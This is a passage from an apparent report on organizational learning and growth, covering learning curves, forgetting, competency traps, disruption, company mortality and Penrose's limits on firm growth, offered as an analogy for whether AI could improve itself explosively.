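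The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was flawed as published and almost trivial once repaired. The pool contains many copies of every type of solver, so the team of the "best" consists of copies of one solver, who all get stuck at the same point. The large random team contains every type, and by assumption some type can always make progress, so it is no surprise that this team wins.

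Thompson's objection seems right, so a company can't use the theorem to decide whether to hire for diversity or for talent. The objection does not refute the simulation, where the teams were small and incomplete. But the values on the simulation's circles are random, so a solver that does well on one circle has learned little that helps on another, and the "best" solvers are hardly experts. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that teams of the best solvers win when the landscape is less random and neighboring points have similar values. Most work that companies do has at least that much structure. Diversity still helps when it makes people's errors less similar, but it does not replace expertise.

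### Which tasks reward size?

Steiner also classified tasks by how they combine the members' contributions, and this predicts fairly well when a larger group will do better.

| The result depends on | Example | What extra people add | Where the gain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of contributions | Testing thousands of chemical compounds | Nearly proportional output | When idling and getting in each other's way cancel out the extra work |
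| The average | Forecasting next year's sales | Private errors cancel out | At the error that everyone shares |
| The best contribution | Finding a bug in a program | A better chance that someone succeeds | When someone almost certainly has the answer, or nobody can recognize it |
| The weakest contribution | Assembling a rocket | More chances of failure | At the smallest group that can do the job |

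Tasks that require everyone to do their part correctly get harder quickly as the group grows. If a hundred people each get their part right 99% of the time, everything goes right only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Companies deal with this by adding inspections and backups, which take up some of the extra people.

Real projects mix all four. A drug company that doubles its research staff from 1,000 to 2,000 can test nearly twice as many compounds, but it will be only slightly better at predicting which disease is worth working on, since the new researchers believe much the same things as the old ones. It also has more teams whose results have to fit together, and any one team can hold up the rest.

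## How do organizations improve themselves, and why does it slow down?

A company can also get better without getting bigger, by making the same thing over and over. In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. On logarithmic scales the graphs looked like straight lines, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*. A straight line on those scales means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of planes built so far doubles. As a formula,

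unit cost = a·X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output (everything the factory has made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Economists call this a learning curve.

Wright's results led to the standard rule of thumb that labor per unit falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles, which engineers call an 80% curve. On such a curve, the hundredth plane takes 80% as much labor as the fiftieth (Hirschmann, 1964, *Profit from the Learning Curve*). If labor for the nth plane is proportional to n^(−b), then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

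| Units made so far | Cost of the latest unit | Extra units needed for the last 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 2 | 80 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 2 |
| 8 | 51 | 4 |
| 16 | 41 | 8 |
| 32 | 33 | 16 |
| 64 | 26 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 512 |

A factory that makes one plane a month roughly halves its cost per plane in the first eight months. It halves the cost again by month 64, and a third time by month 512, more than 42 years after it opened.

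Wright's own curve may have been slightly different. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, it described the average labor cost of all the planes made so far. On an 80% curve, once the factory has made more than a few planes, the labor cost of the latest one is about two-thirds of that average, so both fall by the same percentage each time total production doubles.

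### Can a learning curve explode?

How fast a company improves depends on what it does with the savings. The following calculation is a simplified illustration.

Suppose the company spends a fixed budget B on production every year. Its yearly output is the budget divided by the unit cost, so

dX/dt = (B/a)·X^b

This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with X as the measure of ability and k = b = 0.32. X grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−b)), or about t^1.5. After a hundred years the company has made about 900 times as many units as after one year, and a unit costs about a ninth as much. But progress keeps slowing down. Each doubling of X takes 1.6 times as long as the last, because the company has to make twice as many units, each at 80% of the previous cost.

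Now suppose the company spends all its revenue on the next year's production, and the price stays at 100, the cost of the first unit. When it has made 10 units, a unit costs 48, so selling one pays for about two more. At 100 units, selling one pays for more than four, and at 1,000 units for more than nine. Yearly output q therefore grows at a rate roughly proportional to X^b, once the price is well above the cost. But q is also the rate at which X grows, so each extra unit raises q by an amount proportional to X^b. Adding up these increases gives

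dX/dt ∝ X^(1+b)

Now k is 1.32, and the same learning curve produces an intelligence explosion, at least if we count cumulative output as ability. Each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, so X becomes infinite after five times as long as the first doubling took. With a fixed delay between spending the money and earning it back, X would stay finite, for the reason Ord gives, but it would still grow faster and faster.

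| What the company does | Growth exponent (k) | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same number every year | 0 | 2 times as long as the last |
| Spends the same amount every year | 0.32 | 1.6 times as long |
| Reinvests all revenue at a fixed price | 1.32 | 0.8 times as long |

So diminishing returns to practice don't rule out an explosion. A company can overcome them by practicing more and more, if its savings pay for the extra practice.

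### Why reinvestment doesn't run away

Falling prices are usually one of the problems. If the price falls in step with the cost, selling one unit always pays for the same number of new ones, and k drops from 1.32 to 1. Competitors normally force prices down, but a powerful customer can too. During the Second World War, the US government paid Boeing $242,200 for the first B-17E bomber and $144,824 for the last B-17G, even though Boeing had improved the plane between the two.

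A floor under the cost has the same effect. Mishina reports that a B-17 airframe took about 143,000 hours of direct labor in September 1941 and about 15,000 in August 1944. Hours fell by 89% but the price fell by only 40%, partly because materials made up most of the cost of a plane. Riveters get faster with practice, but they still need the same amount of aluminum. Once the cost is close to its floor, a company that reinvests everything grows exponentially at best.

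A lack of demand can stop growth altogether. To double its cumulative output, a company has to find as many buyers as it has had in its entire history. Lockheed found buyers for only 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, while competing with a very similar plane from McDonnell Douglas. According to *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), the price rarely exceeded the cost of making one more plane, and the program lost several billion dollars. Lockheed had learned a great deal but had no profits from the plane to reinvest. Even a company with plenty of profits and customers can hire and train only so many people a year.

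### How much of it is learning?

The formula makes cost depend only on cumulative output, but practice may not cause the whole fall in cost. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright thought workers became more proficient, but he also mentioned fewer design changes, set-up time spread over more planes, and better tooling that let less skilled workers do the job.

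Mishina notices that these reasons closely match those Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of pin makers. Smith's ten workers together made 48,000 pins a day, though none could have made 20 alone. But Smith was explaining the advantages of large scale, meaning a high rate of output. Most factories speed up as they gain experience, so their rate of output and cumulative output rise together, which makes it hard to tell from the statistics which one lowers costs.

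Investment can also be mistaken for learning. Economists' favorite example of learning used to be the Liberty ships, cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Thompson used records from the National Archives to account for the yards' equipment. This changed the estimated rate of learning, which means some of the apparent learning was investment. The yards also built faster partly by lowering the quality of the ships.

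Organizations do learn. A Swedish ironworks at Horndal made no new investments for 15 years, yet its output per hour rose by about 2% a year. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) provides better evidence from a car plant whose equipment stayed the same for a whole year. The plant had just introduced a redesigned car and a new way of organizing the work. In mid-August it averaged about 70 defects per car, and eight weeks later the number had fallen by more than 80%.

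Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had trained by watching the first shift for a week. Almost immediately, they made fewer defects than the first shift was making at the time. If the plant's knowledge had been mainly in the first shift's memory and skills, the second shift should have started near 70 defects and reduced them gradually. Levitt and his co-authors conclude that most of the knowledge was in the plant's organization and equipment. Worker absences also had little effect on defects, which fits this explanation.

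This matters for the comparison with AI because a company can sometimes copy what it has learned quickly. Training another engineer takes years, but once the plant had fixed its procedures, a new worker needed only a week to learn them. The gains from those fixes still ran out. The plant had made the previous version of the car for over six years, and its defect rate hardly changed in the final year.

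### What organizations forget

Companies can also get worse at things. The labor needed to build each Lockheed L-1011 followed a normal learning curve for 112 planes, falling to about a sixth of what the first one took. Then it rose again and reached a new peak at plane 181.

Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed forgot. Its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and when orders fell it laid people off. It often couldn't get the same people back later, and union rules made this worse. Vacancies went to existing employees first, so filling one job could move people in as many as ten positions, and each of them needed retraining. To account for this, Benkard replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks every month:

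E_t = δ·E_(t−1) + q_(t−1)

Here E is experience, q is the number of planes finished in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives the month. The best estimate of δ was about 0.96, so 61% of Lockheed's experience survived a year. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane, about 70% of its experience carried over.

If this is right, practice at a constant rate eventually brings no further improvement. A factory that makes two planes a month gains two planes' worth of experience each month and loses 4% of what it already has. Once it has 50 planes' worth, the loss equals the gain and its costs stop falling. With a fixed budget, X would keep growing, but the company's ability would level off. Forgetting would do much less to stop a company that reinvested everything at a fixed price, because once its output was growing quickly, a loss of 4% a month would hardly matter.

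Economists disagree about how much organizations forget. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a challenge to Benkard by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, the last two former economists at McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Their model also included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded planes whose owners wanted parts from unfinished ones. It fitted the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 very well without including any organizational forgetting.

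Their strike evidence isn't very convincing, since most workers come back after a strike and Benkard was mainly concerned with workers who don't return. Their point about parts shortages is better, though they had no figures on shortages at Lockheed and had to use a substitute. In their analysis of the L-1011, forgetting became much less important but did not disappear.

Researchers also disagree about how quickly shipyards forget what they learn. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found a much lower rate, possibly zero. Forgetting probably matters most where the knowledge is in people's heads. An aircraft worker, for example, may spend four weeks on one assembly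 and then not repeat some of the steps for a long time, which makes them easy to forget.

### Improving on purpose

Learning curves reflect both practice and deliberate changes by managers. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does management matter?*, tested deliberate changes more directly by giving free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the experiment covered 28 plants owned by 17 firms near Mumbai. Many of the factories were dirty and disorganized, and on average 19% of their workers spent their time checking and mending faulty cloth.

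Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. They then spent four months helping the plants of 11 firms adopt 38 practices, such as tidying the floor, recording defects by type and discussing them daily. The other six firms got only the diagnosis during this time. Afterwards the consultants advised every plant for about a day and a half a month in return for more data. The plants that got the four months of help became 17% more productive in the first year. Their defects fell by about half, and the researchers estimated that annual profits rose by $325,000 per plant.

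These practices were standard in American, European and Japanese factories, so it is strange that the firms hadn't already adopted them. The researchers tentatively blame a lack of information. The owners apparently didn't believe that simple practices like counting defects would pay, and they had often never heard of the less common ones. A company can fail to improve because nobody in it knows what a better company looks like. But the experiment is limited as evidence about runaway growth, because the firms were catching up with methods that others had developed over decades. Once a firm has adopted all 38 practices, it can't get the 17% gain from them again.

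When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment, they found that the plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control group (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. So competitors don't always copy a good idea quickly, even when it is very profitable.

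Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. Even keeping an old improvement takes someone's attention. Losing half of the practices in nine years means losing about 7% a year. If the directors have time to introduce three new practices a year, the firm will level off at about 40, because it will then lose old ones as fast as it adds new ones. To keep improving, it has to find more management time or make the practices easier to keep.

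### Getting better at getting better

Toyota is probably the best-known example of a company that works on how it improves. Taiichi Ohno and others developed its production system in the decades after the Second World War. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and if they can't fix it in time, the line stops. This is expensive, but it makes people look for the cause of a defect while the evidence is still in front of them. Ohno told them to keep asking why, typically five times, until they found a cause worth fixing.

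Toyota also teaches people how to find improvements. Steven Spear and Kent Bowen, who studied the system in more than 40 plants, reported in 1999 that workers there treated a change as an experiment. A more experienced colleague taught them to predict what the change would do, try it, and compare the result with the prediction. Many of these workers could later teach others. So Toyota improves its ability to improve, which is recursive self-improvement in a fairly strong sense.

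Companies could also get much better at learning. *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (Argote and Epple, 1990) reports that some organizations make remarkable gains with experience while others learn little or nothing. Good management might raise b in the formula. But on a fixed budget k equals b, so an explosion requires b to be above 1, which means that every doubling of output cuts the cost by more than half. Mishina's simplest estimate for the B-17 is a cut of 28%, or a b of about 0.47. Even Benkard's highest estimates, of about 40% before any loss from forgetting, give a b of only 0.74.

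Toyota's history doesn't look like an explosion either. It took about six decades after the war to become the world's largest carmaker, and its factories still use the cord and the repeated whys. If each improvement in its methods had made the next one come much sooner, it would probably have replaced these long ago. This is weak evidence, since Toyota may have kept them because they are good. A better test would be whether Toyota reaches a given defect rate faster with each successive car model.

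### Old brains, new rules

Yudkowsky thinks no company has had an intelligence explosion because a company can't redesign the human minds it consists of. He argues on Arbital that this prevents a corporation from changing most of its basic algorithms, and that crude attempts to improve them tend to produce bureaucracy. An AI without this limit might gain more from each round of improvement.

Companies are stuck with human minds, but they can change a lot around them. In 1982 General Motors closed a car plant in Fremont, California, that was notorious for absenteeism and bad quality. It reopened in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota, using Toyota's methods and mostly the same workers. By the end of 1986 it was more productive than any other GM plant, according to the management scholar Paul Adler. Companies also change their tools and choose whom they hire, and these changes can add up to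 a large difference in ability.

The fixed-members objection is therefore wrong if it means that organizations can hardly improve, but it is more convincing as a claim about acceleration. Better rules help people waste less of their ability, but once they waste very little, there isn't much left to gain. Hiring cleverer people works until a company has the best it can attract, and its competitors want them too. Tools don't have such an obvious limit, but people still have to decide what to do with them. Suppose a project to improve a factory takes ten weeks, and people spend two of those weeks understanding the problem and agreeing on a solution. Even if better tools reduced the other eight weeks to nothing, the company could improve itself only five times as fast, unless it also shortened those two weeks.

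## Why do successful organizations stop improving?

Toyota may have kept the andon cord and the "five whys" because nothing better exists. Or decades of practice may have made the company so good at its usual methods that a better one looks worse whenever anyone tries it.

### The competency trap

Suppose a factory earns 10 a month using an old, well-practiced method. A new method could eventually earn 15, but it earns only 6 in its first month because nobody is used to it. Each month of practice then closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 15.

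| Month with the new method | It earns | Compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 9.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 10.4 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 11.3 | +1.3 |
| 8 | 13.1 | +3.1 |

The factory loses about 7 over the first three months after switching and makes this up by the end of the eighth. But a manager who tries the new method for a month sees 6 instead of 10 and goes back to the old one. Barbara Levitt and James March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this a competency trap. The company keeps using the worse method because it gives good results, so it never gets enough practice with the better one to benefit from it. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine.

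Getting better at the old method makes the trap worse. If the factory had already raised its earnings to 12 a month, the new method would earn less than the old one for five months instead of three, and switching would cost about 15 instead of 7.

Levitt and March thought the trap was less likely if the new method was much better than the old one. If the new method could reach 30 in the example, it would overtake the old one in the second month. Getting good at the new method quickly also helps, but learning quickly which method to use can hurt, because the company drops the new one after its first bad month.

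Managers would accept the early losses if they knew the new method would reach 15, but nobody knows this in advance, and many new methods never become any good. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called trying new possibilities exploration and refining familiar ones exploitation. Exploitation usually brings gains sooner and more reliably, so a company that learns from its results will tend to exploit more and explore less, even if exploring would bring larger gains in the long run.

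### Learning from each other too fast

March also used a simulation to show how an organization can run out of new ideas. Its world consists of 30 facts, each of which is either 1 or −1. The organization has 50 members, who start with random beliefs about the facts and on some have no belief at all. It also has a code, which represents its official rules and accepted wisdom and starts out blank. Two things happen in every round:

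- Members learn from the code. Where a member disagrees with it, the member adopts its view with probability p₁.
- The code changes to match the best members. March takes the members who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it switches to their view with a probability that rises with a second number, p₂, and with the size of the majority. If p₂ is 0.5 and those who disagree outnumber the rest by three, the probability is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³).

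Nobody can check the facts directly. Knowledge improves only because the code copies the better members and everyone copies the code, including its mistakes.

March ran each version 80 times. The members and the code eventually agreed about everything, though they were not always right. When members learned faster, they agreed sooner but on average knew less in the end. The organization learned by far the most when its members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them.

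To see why, suppose the code is wrong about a fact and one member is right. If p₁ is 0.9, she has only a 10% chance of still holding the right belief after one round. If p₁ is 0.1, she has a 59% chance of keeping it for five rounds, which gives the code more time to adopt it. But before everyone agrees, fast learners know more than slow ones, partly because of what the slow ones contribute. An employee who wants to be right therefore has little reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some slow learners.

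Replacing members can help for the same reason. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but some of what they know isn't in the code yet. This matters most when the world changes. In one version, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping every round. Without newcomers, the code improved for a while and then got worse until it was no better than guessing, because everyone agreed and nobody was left to correct it. When newcomers replaced 10% of the members each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

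Lockheed, by contrast, probably got worse at building planes when experienced workers left, perhaps because much of its knowledge was in their heads. In March's model, knowledge stays in the code when people leave. Even there, turnover does harm if members learn slowly, since they leave before they have learned much.

The model is too pessimistic about work that gives quick feedback. A car plant can count its defects every day, so its workers can discover that an official rule is wrong even if they all believed it. The model probably fits strategy better, because a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and may not know even then.

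### When the parts fit together differently

Some improvements are hard for a company to recognize even when it can examine them. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied changes in how a product's parts fit together, as opposed to the parts themselves. Engineers who have made the same kind of product for years stop asking how the parts should interact. They have learned which colleagues to talk to and which details to ignore, and these habits may be wrong for a new design.

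Henderson and Clark drew their evidence from aligners, the machines chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer. Proximity aligners leave a tiny gap instead, so they need a much more precise mechanism for setting it. Kasper's machines could also work with a gap, but customers rarely used them that way. When Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded it was a copy of their own. They judged it by the criteria they had developed for contact aligners, in which the improved mechanism hardly mattered. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

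Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) calls aligners a relatively pure example of supply-side disruption, a change in how companies build the product. The better-known theory of disruption is about customers.

### The innovator's dilemma

Clayton Christensen developed that theory from the history of the computer disk drive industry, which changed very quickly. According to *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997), 17 companies made disk drives in 1976, and by 1995 all of them except IBM had failed or sold the business.

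Over this period the disks shrank from 14 inches in diameter to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. Smaller drives held less data at first, so they were of little use to the leading companies' best customers, such as mainframe makers, who wanted 14-inch drives rather than the small ones made for minicomputers. Christensen and Bower (1996) found that companies gave money and staff to projects that powerful customers wanted, and that projects without customers made little progress. But small drives improved faster than customers' needs grew. Eventually they were good enough for the main market, and the newcomers who made them took it over.

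The dilemma is that listening to customers and investing where profits are highest is usually good management, so the theory predicts that companies can fail because of the habits that made them successful. But success isn't the only reason disk-drive companies fail, since 109 of the 129 companies that Christensen counted entering the industry after 1976 also failed. Newcomers did well as a group partly because there were so many of them.

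A simpler explanation for why established companies were slow is that a new drive would take sales from their old ones, which economists call cannibalization. Suppose a company earns 10 from its old drives, and a new drive would earn 12 but cost 5 to develop. A newcomer would gain 7 by making it. If the new drive replaced all of the established company's old sales, that company's earnings would rise by only 2, so it would lose 3 overall. But if a newcomer is about to take those sales anyway, the established company would also gain 7 by making the new drive.

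*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) tried to measure how much cannibalization, the loss of a company's existing sales to its own new product, mattered when desktop computers switched from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. In its model, fitted to what real companies did between 1981 and 1998, companies chose each year whether to leave the market, stay as they were or adopt the new drive. Cannibalization explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established companies and newcomers. The established companies could adopt the new drive more cheaply than newcomers, so it seems that many were able to improve but had less to gain from it.

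Cannibalization matters for the argument from organizations because it has little to do with the limits of human minds. Any company that cares about profit has less reason to replace a product that already sells well.

### How often does disruption happen?

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples. They asked roughly 80 experts on these industries whether each case had four elements of the theory.

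| Element of the theory | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products improved beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Established companies could have responded but didn't | 47 |
| Established companies floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Seven cases is few, especially since Christensen and Raynor chose the sample themselves. It is also not many more than the four or five we would expect to have all four elements by coincidence if the elements were unrelated (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62).

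Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. The objection is reasonable, because the low total is largely due to the second element. A company that fails to respond to a threat it could have met has stopped improving in an important way, whether or not its products were better than customers needed. The table implies that at least 18 cases, and possibly as many as 47, combined this failure with floundering.

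The theory is weaker at prediction. Christensen and Bower warned that companies that stuck with 2.5-inch drives would lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones, but manufacturers have since stopped making the 1.8-inch drives. *Disruptive Timing* also argues that many disruptions are delayed, temporary or partial.

King and Baatartogtokh suggest other reasons why established companies struggled. Some had expensive obligations to retired workers. In at least 40% of the cases, scale had become more valuable, which left room for fewer companies. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered the established companies. When thousands of people started businesses on the early internet, most failed, but some were likely to find a better business model than the few existing companies.

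March's 1991 paper explains why a company can lose a race against many rivals even if it is better than they are on average. Suppose a hundred rivals have results that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company exactly like them comes first about 1% of the time. If practice raises its average to 0.5 but halves its standard deviation, it comes first less than 0.1% of the time, because beating all hundred rivals takes an exceptional result and a more reliable company has fewer of them.

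### How long do companies last?

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. The study covered 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. The risk should have fallen with age if companies got steadily better at surviving, or risen if they became more rigid.

About half of the companies disappeared within a decade of entering the data. The estimated half-life is 7 years if we count only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period, but this leaves out the ones that lasted longest. Methods that include them give 10.5 to 12 years. With a half-life of ten years, a company has about a 7% chance of disappearing in any given year, whether it has been listed for five years or fifty.

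But most of these companies didn't go out of business. Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead once it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions were the most common cause, at 45%, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up only 8%. An acquired company may have been failing, or it may have been so good that the buyer paid a high price. Its staff and methods can also survive inside the buyer. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* describes how a dozen global makers of disk drives consolidated into three in twenty years, but the knowledge of the other nine didn't necessarily disappear.

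The data also leave out startups that failed before they were listed, so a constant risk may not apply to very young companies. The result is evidence against the idea that a typical listed company builds an ever larger lead over its rivals, since such a lead should make it safer. But it doesn't show that companies stop improving, because a company's risk can stay the same if it and its competitors all improve at the same speed.

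In a 2013 draft, Igami reports that only about half of the established disk drive companies ever moved to the next size of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Yet average drive capacity kept rising at a roughly constant rate. The industry could keep improving because new companies took over when old ones fell behind.

### Does decay prevent an explosion?

An organization's ability can decay as the world changes and its habits go out of date, so its gains don't simply compound. We can add this to the growth equation by subtracting a fixed share of ability, d, each year:

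dI/dt = c·I^k − d·I

Suppose ability starts at 1, c is 0.1 and d is 0.02, so the organization loses 2% of its ability a year. If k is 0.5, its ability levels off at 25. If k is 1, it grows at 8% a year instead of 10%. But if k is 2, ability still becomes infinite, after about 11 years instead of 10.

A competency trap can do more to prevent an explosion than steady decay can, because the trap gets worse as the organization gets better. In the factory example, raising the old method's earnings from 10 to 12 doubled the cost of switching. Cannibalization also grows with the profits a company has to protect. Obstacles that grow with success could lower k enough to prevent an explosion, but nobody seems to have measured whether they grow fast enough in real companies.

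### A law or a tendency?

The physicist Geoffrey West, one of Daepp's co-authors, told strategy+business, "Cities live forever, but all companies die." A constant risk of dying implies that every company will eventually disappear, but it doesn't explain why, and sixty years of data are too few to show much about companies that last for centuries.

Slightly more companies also seem to live for a long time than a constant risk would predict. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* reports that 19 of 1,513 British companies survived the 70 years after 1948. A half-life of ten years would leave about 12. The difference is small enough that it could be luck, but Daepp and colleagues also noticed signs that more companies live for a very long time than their simplest model predicts.

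The obstacles to improvement seem even less inevitable. In 29 of King and Baatartogtokh's 77 cases, the established companies didn't flounder. Seagate was slow to see the value of 3.5-inch drives but lost its industry lead only temporarily. In March's model, an organization can keep learning if it brings in new people without training them too quickly to agree with it.

Companies can also escape without improving faster and faster, by finding a new use for what they already know. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King (2017) compares Kodak and Fujifilm, which both made photographic film when digital cameras arrived. Kodak moved into digital cameras and at one point had 28% of the North American market, but it still went bankrupt. Fujifilm made some digital cameras, but it also used its knowledge of chemistry to make coatings for flat-panel displays. By 2017 Fujifilm was a $21 billion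 business, and digital cameras made up only about 5% of it.

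## How fast can a firm grow?

A company that finds a new use for what it knows, as Fujifilm did, still needs people who can run the new business. The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a shortage of such people limits how fast any firm can grow. She had talked to managers and spent six weeks studying a company called Hercules Powder. These managers struggled with the strain of growing, whereas economists at the time mostly asked how large a firm could get before it became inefficient.

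### Penrose's argument

Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, summarizes the argument in wording close to Penrose's own. It has five steps:

1. Firms don't grow automatically. Managers have to plan each expansion and carry it out while they keep the existing business running.
2. They can do this well only if they know the firm and one another. The way a firm makes decisions is too complicated to write down as a blueprint for newcomers.
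3. People get this knowledge only by working together in the firm, so the firm can't hire anyone who already has it.
4. The existing managers have to teach the newcomers, which leaves them less time to plan the next expansion.
5. The number of experienced managers a firm has now therefore limits how many it can add in the next period. If it adds more than that, it becomes less efficient.

Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. It limits a firm's rate of growth, not its final size, because newcomers eventually gain enough experience to teach others, and managers who have finished one expansion have time for another. In a study of Hercules Powder, Penrose (1960) concluded that a firm's available resources limit its expansion, while its unused resources encourage it to expand.

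The third step is partly true by definition, since nobody outside a firm can have experience inside it. The important questions are how long newcomers take to get that experience and how badly they do the job until then. Both presumably vary a lot between jobs. A new manager at a fast-food chain may need a few months, while a new head of aircraft design may need many years.

### From ten managers to 320

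Suppose a firm has ten experienced managers, and each can bring one newcomer up to the same standard every two years. The firm will have 20 experienced managers after two years, 40 after four and 320 after ten. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year (a factor of √2). If each manager can handle only a fixed amount of business, the firm can't grow faster than that for long.

Training time and dropouts change the result. If training takes T years, each manager trains one newcomer at a time, a share r of experienced managers stays through each training period, and a share q of newcomers stays at the end of it, then

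yearly growth = (r + q)^(1/T) − 1

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Managers after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Training takes two years and everyone stays | 41% | 320 |
| Training takes one year | 100% | 10,240 |
| Training takes four years | 19% | 57 |
| Training takes two years and a quarter of newcomers leave | 32% | 164 |
| A fifth of experienced managers also leave every two years | 24% | 89 |

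All of this assumes that managers have time to teach. Suppose running the existing business takes 70% of a manager's time, teaching a newcomer takes 20%, and planning the expansion that the newcomer will run takes 10%. Each manager then has time for exactly one newcomer. If teaching took 30%, every four managers would have time for only three newcomers, and growth would fall from 41% to 32% a year.

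In the growth equation, k is 1 here, because twice as many experienced managers can train twice as many newcomers. Penrose's limit could therefore explain why firms don't explode, but it can't explain why most grow so slowly. At 41% a year, the ten managers would become more than 300 million in fifty years, so something else must stop this growth long before then.

For k to be above 1, training would have to get quicker as the firm grew. A firm might manage this for a while by writing better manuals. But people can't learn a job instantly, and once training time stopped falling, growth would be exponential again.

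### The cost of hurrying

Penrose wrote in words, and Hirofumi Uzawa turned part of the argument into mathematics in papers of 1968 and 1969. Uzawa (2002), in *Intergenerational Equity and Dynamic Duality Principles*, restates it with what he calls the Penrose function:

dK/dt = φ(A, K)

Here K is the stock of capital, such as buildings and machines, and A is investment spending. More spending makes capital grow faster, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A firm therefore has to spend more than twice as much to grow twice as fast.

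Economists often write the same idea as an extra cost of expanding. Groth (2017), in *Fixed capital investment and Tobin's q*, includes planning, reorganizing the plant and retraining workers in this cost, and gives the example

G = ½·β·I²/K

where I is the amount of capital added in a year and β determines how expensive it is to hurry. Suppose a firm of size 100 wants to add 40 units, β is 5, and each new unit earns 0.5 a year, starting the year after the firm adds it. To keep the arithmetic simple, K stays at 100 in the formula.

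| Years taken | Units added per year | Extra cost of expanding | Profit lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Halving the speed cuts the yearly cost to a quarter, and the firm pays it for twice as long, so expanding costs half as much in total. But the firm also earns the profits later. The two-year schedule is the best of the three, so even a firm with a good opportunity and plenty of money may spread out its expansion.

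Dividing by K makes the cost depend on the growth rate, so a firm of size 1,000 can add 400 units in a year for the same cost per unit as a firm of size 100 that adds 40. Groth gives a simpler version without K, in which adding 400 units costs a hundred times as much as adding 40, however large the firm is. A firm unwilling to pay more per unit as it grew would then add the same number of units every year, and k would be 0. Penrose's argument favors the version with K, since a larger firm has more people who can teach.

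Neither version contains any managers. Otaki (2013), in *The evaluation of dexterity and a theory of the growth of a firm*, objects that Uzawa attributed a firm's skills entirely to its capital, when it seems more natural that employees acquire them through experience. The objection matters when employees leave, as they did at Lockheed. It also makes slow investment poor evidence for Penrose's explanation. Groth mentions research in which firms closed only about a third of the gap between their actual and desired capital within a year, but those firms might have been waiting for machines rather than managers.

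### Does fast growth slow the next round?

Researchers can't easily observe how much time managers spend teaching, so most instead test the theory's prediction that a firm that grows too fast in one period will slow down in the next.

Suppose 100 experienced managers take on 200 newcomers but can teach only 100 of them in two years. The firm then has 200 experienced managers and 100 people who still need teaching. Over the next two years it can teach these 100 and 100 new recruits, so it grows from 300 people to 400. Its growth has dropped from 200% to 33%. A firm that took on only as many people as it could teach would have gone from 100 to 200 to 400. The first firm ends up no larger, and it has paid 100 people for two years before they were much use.

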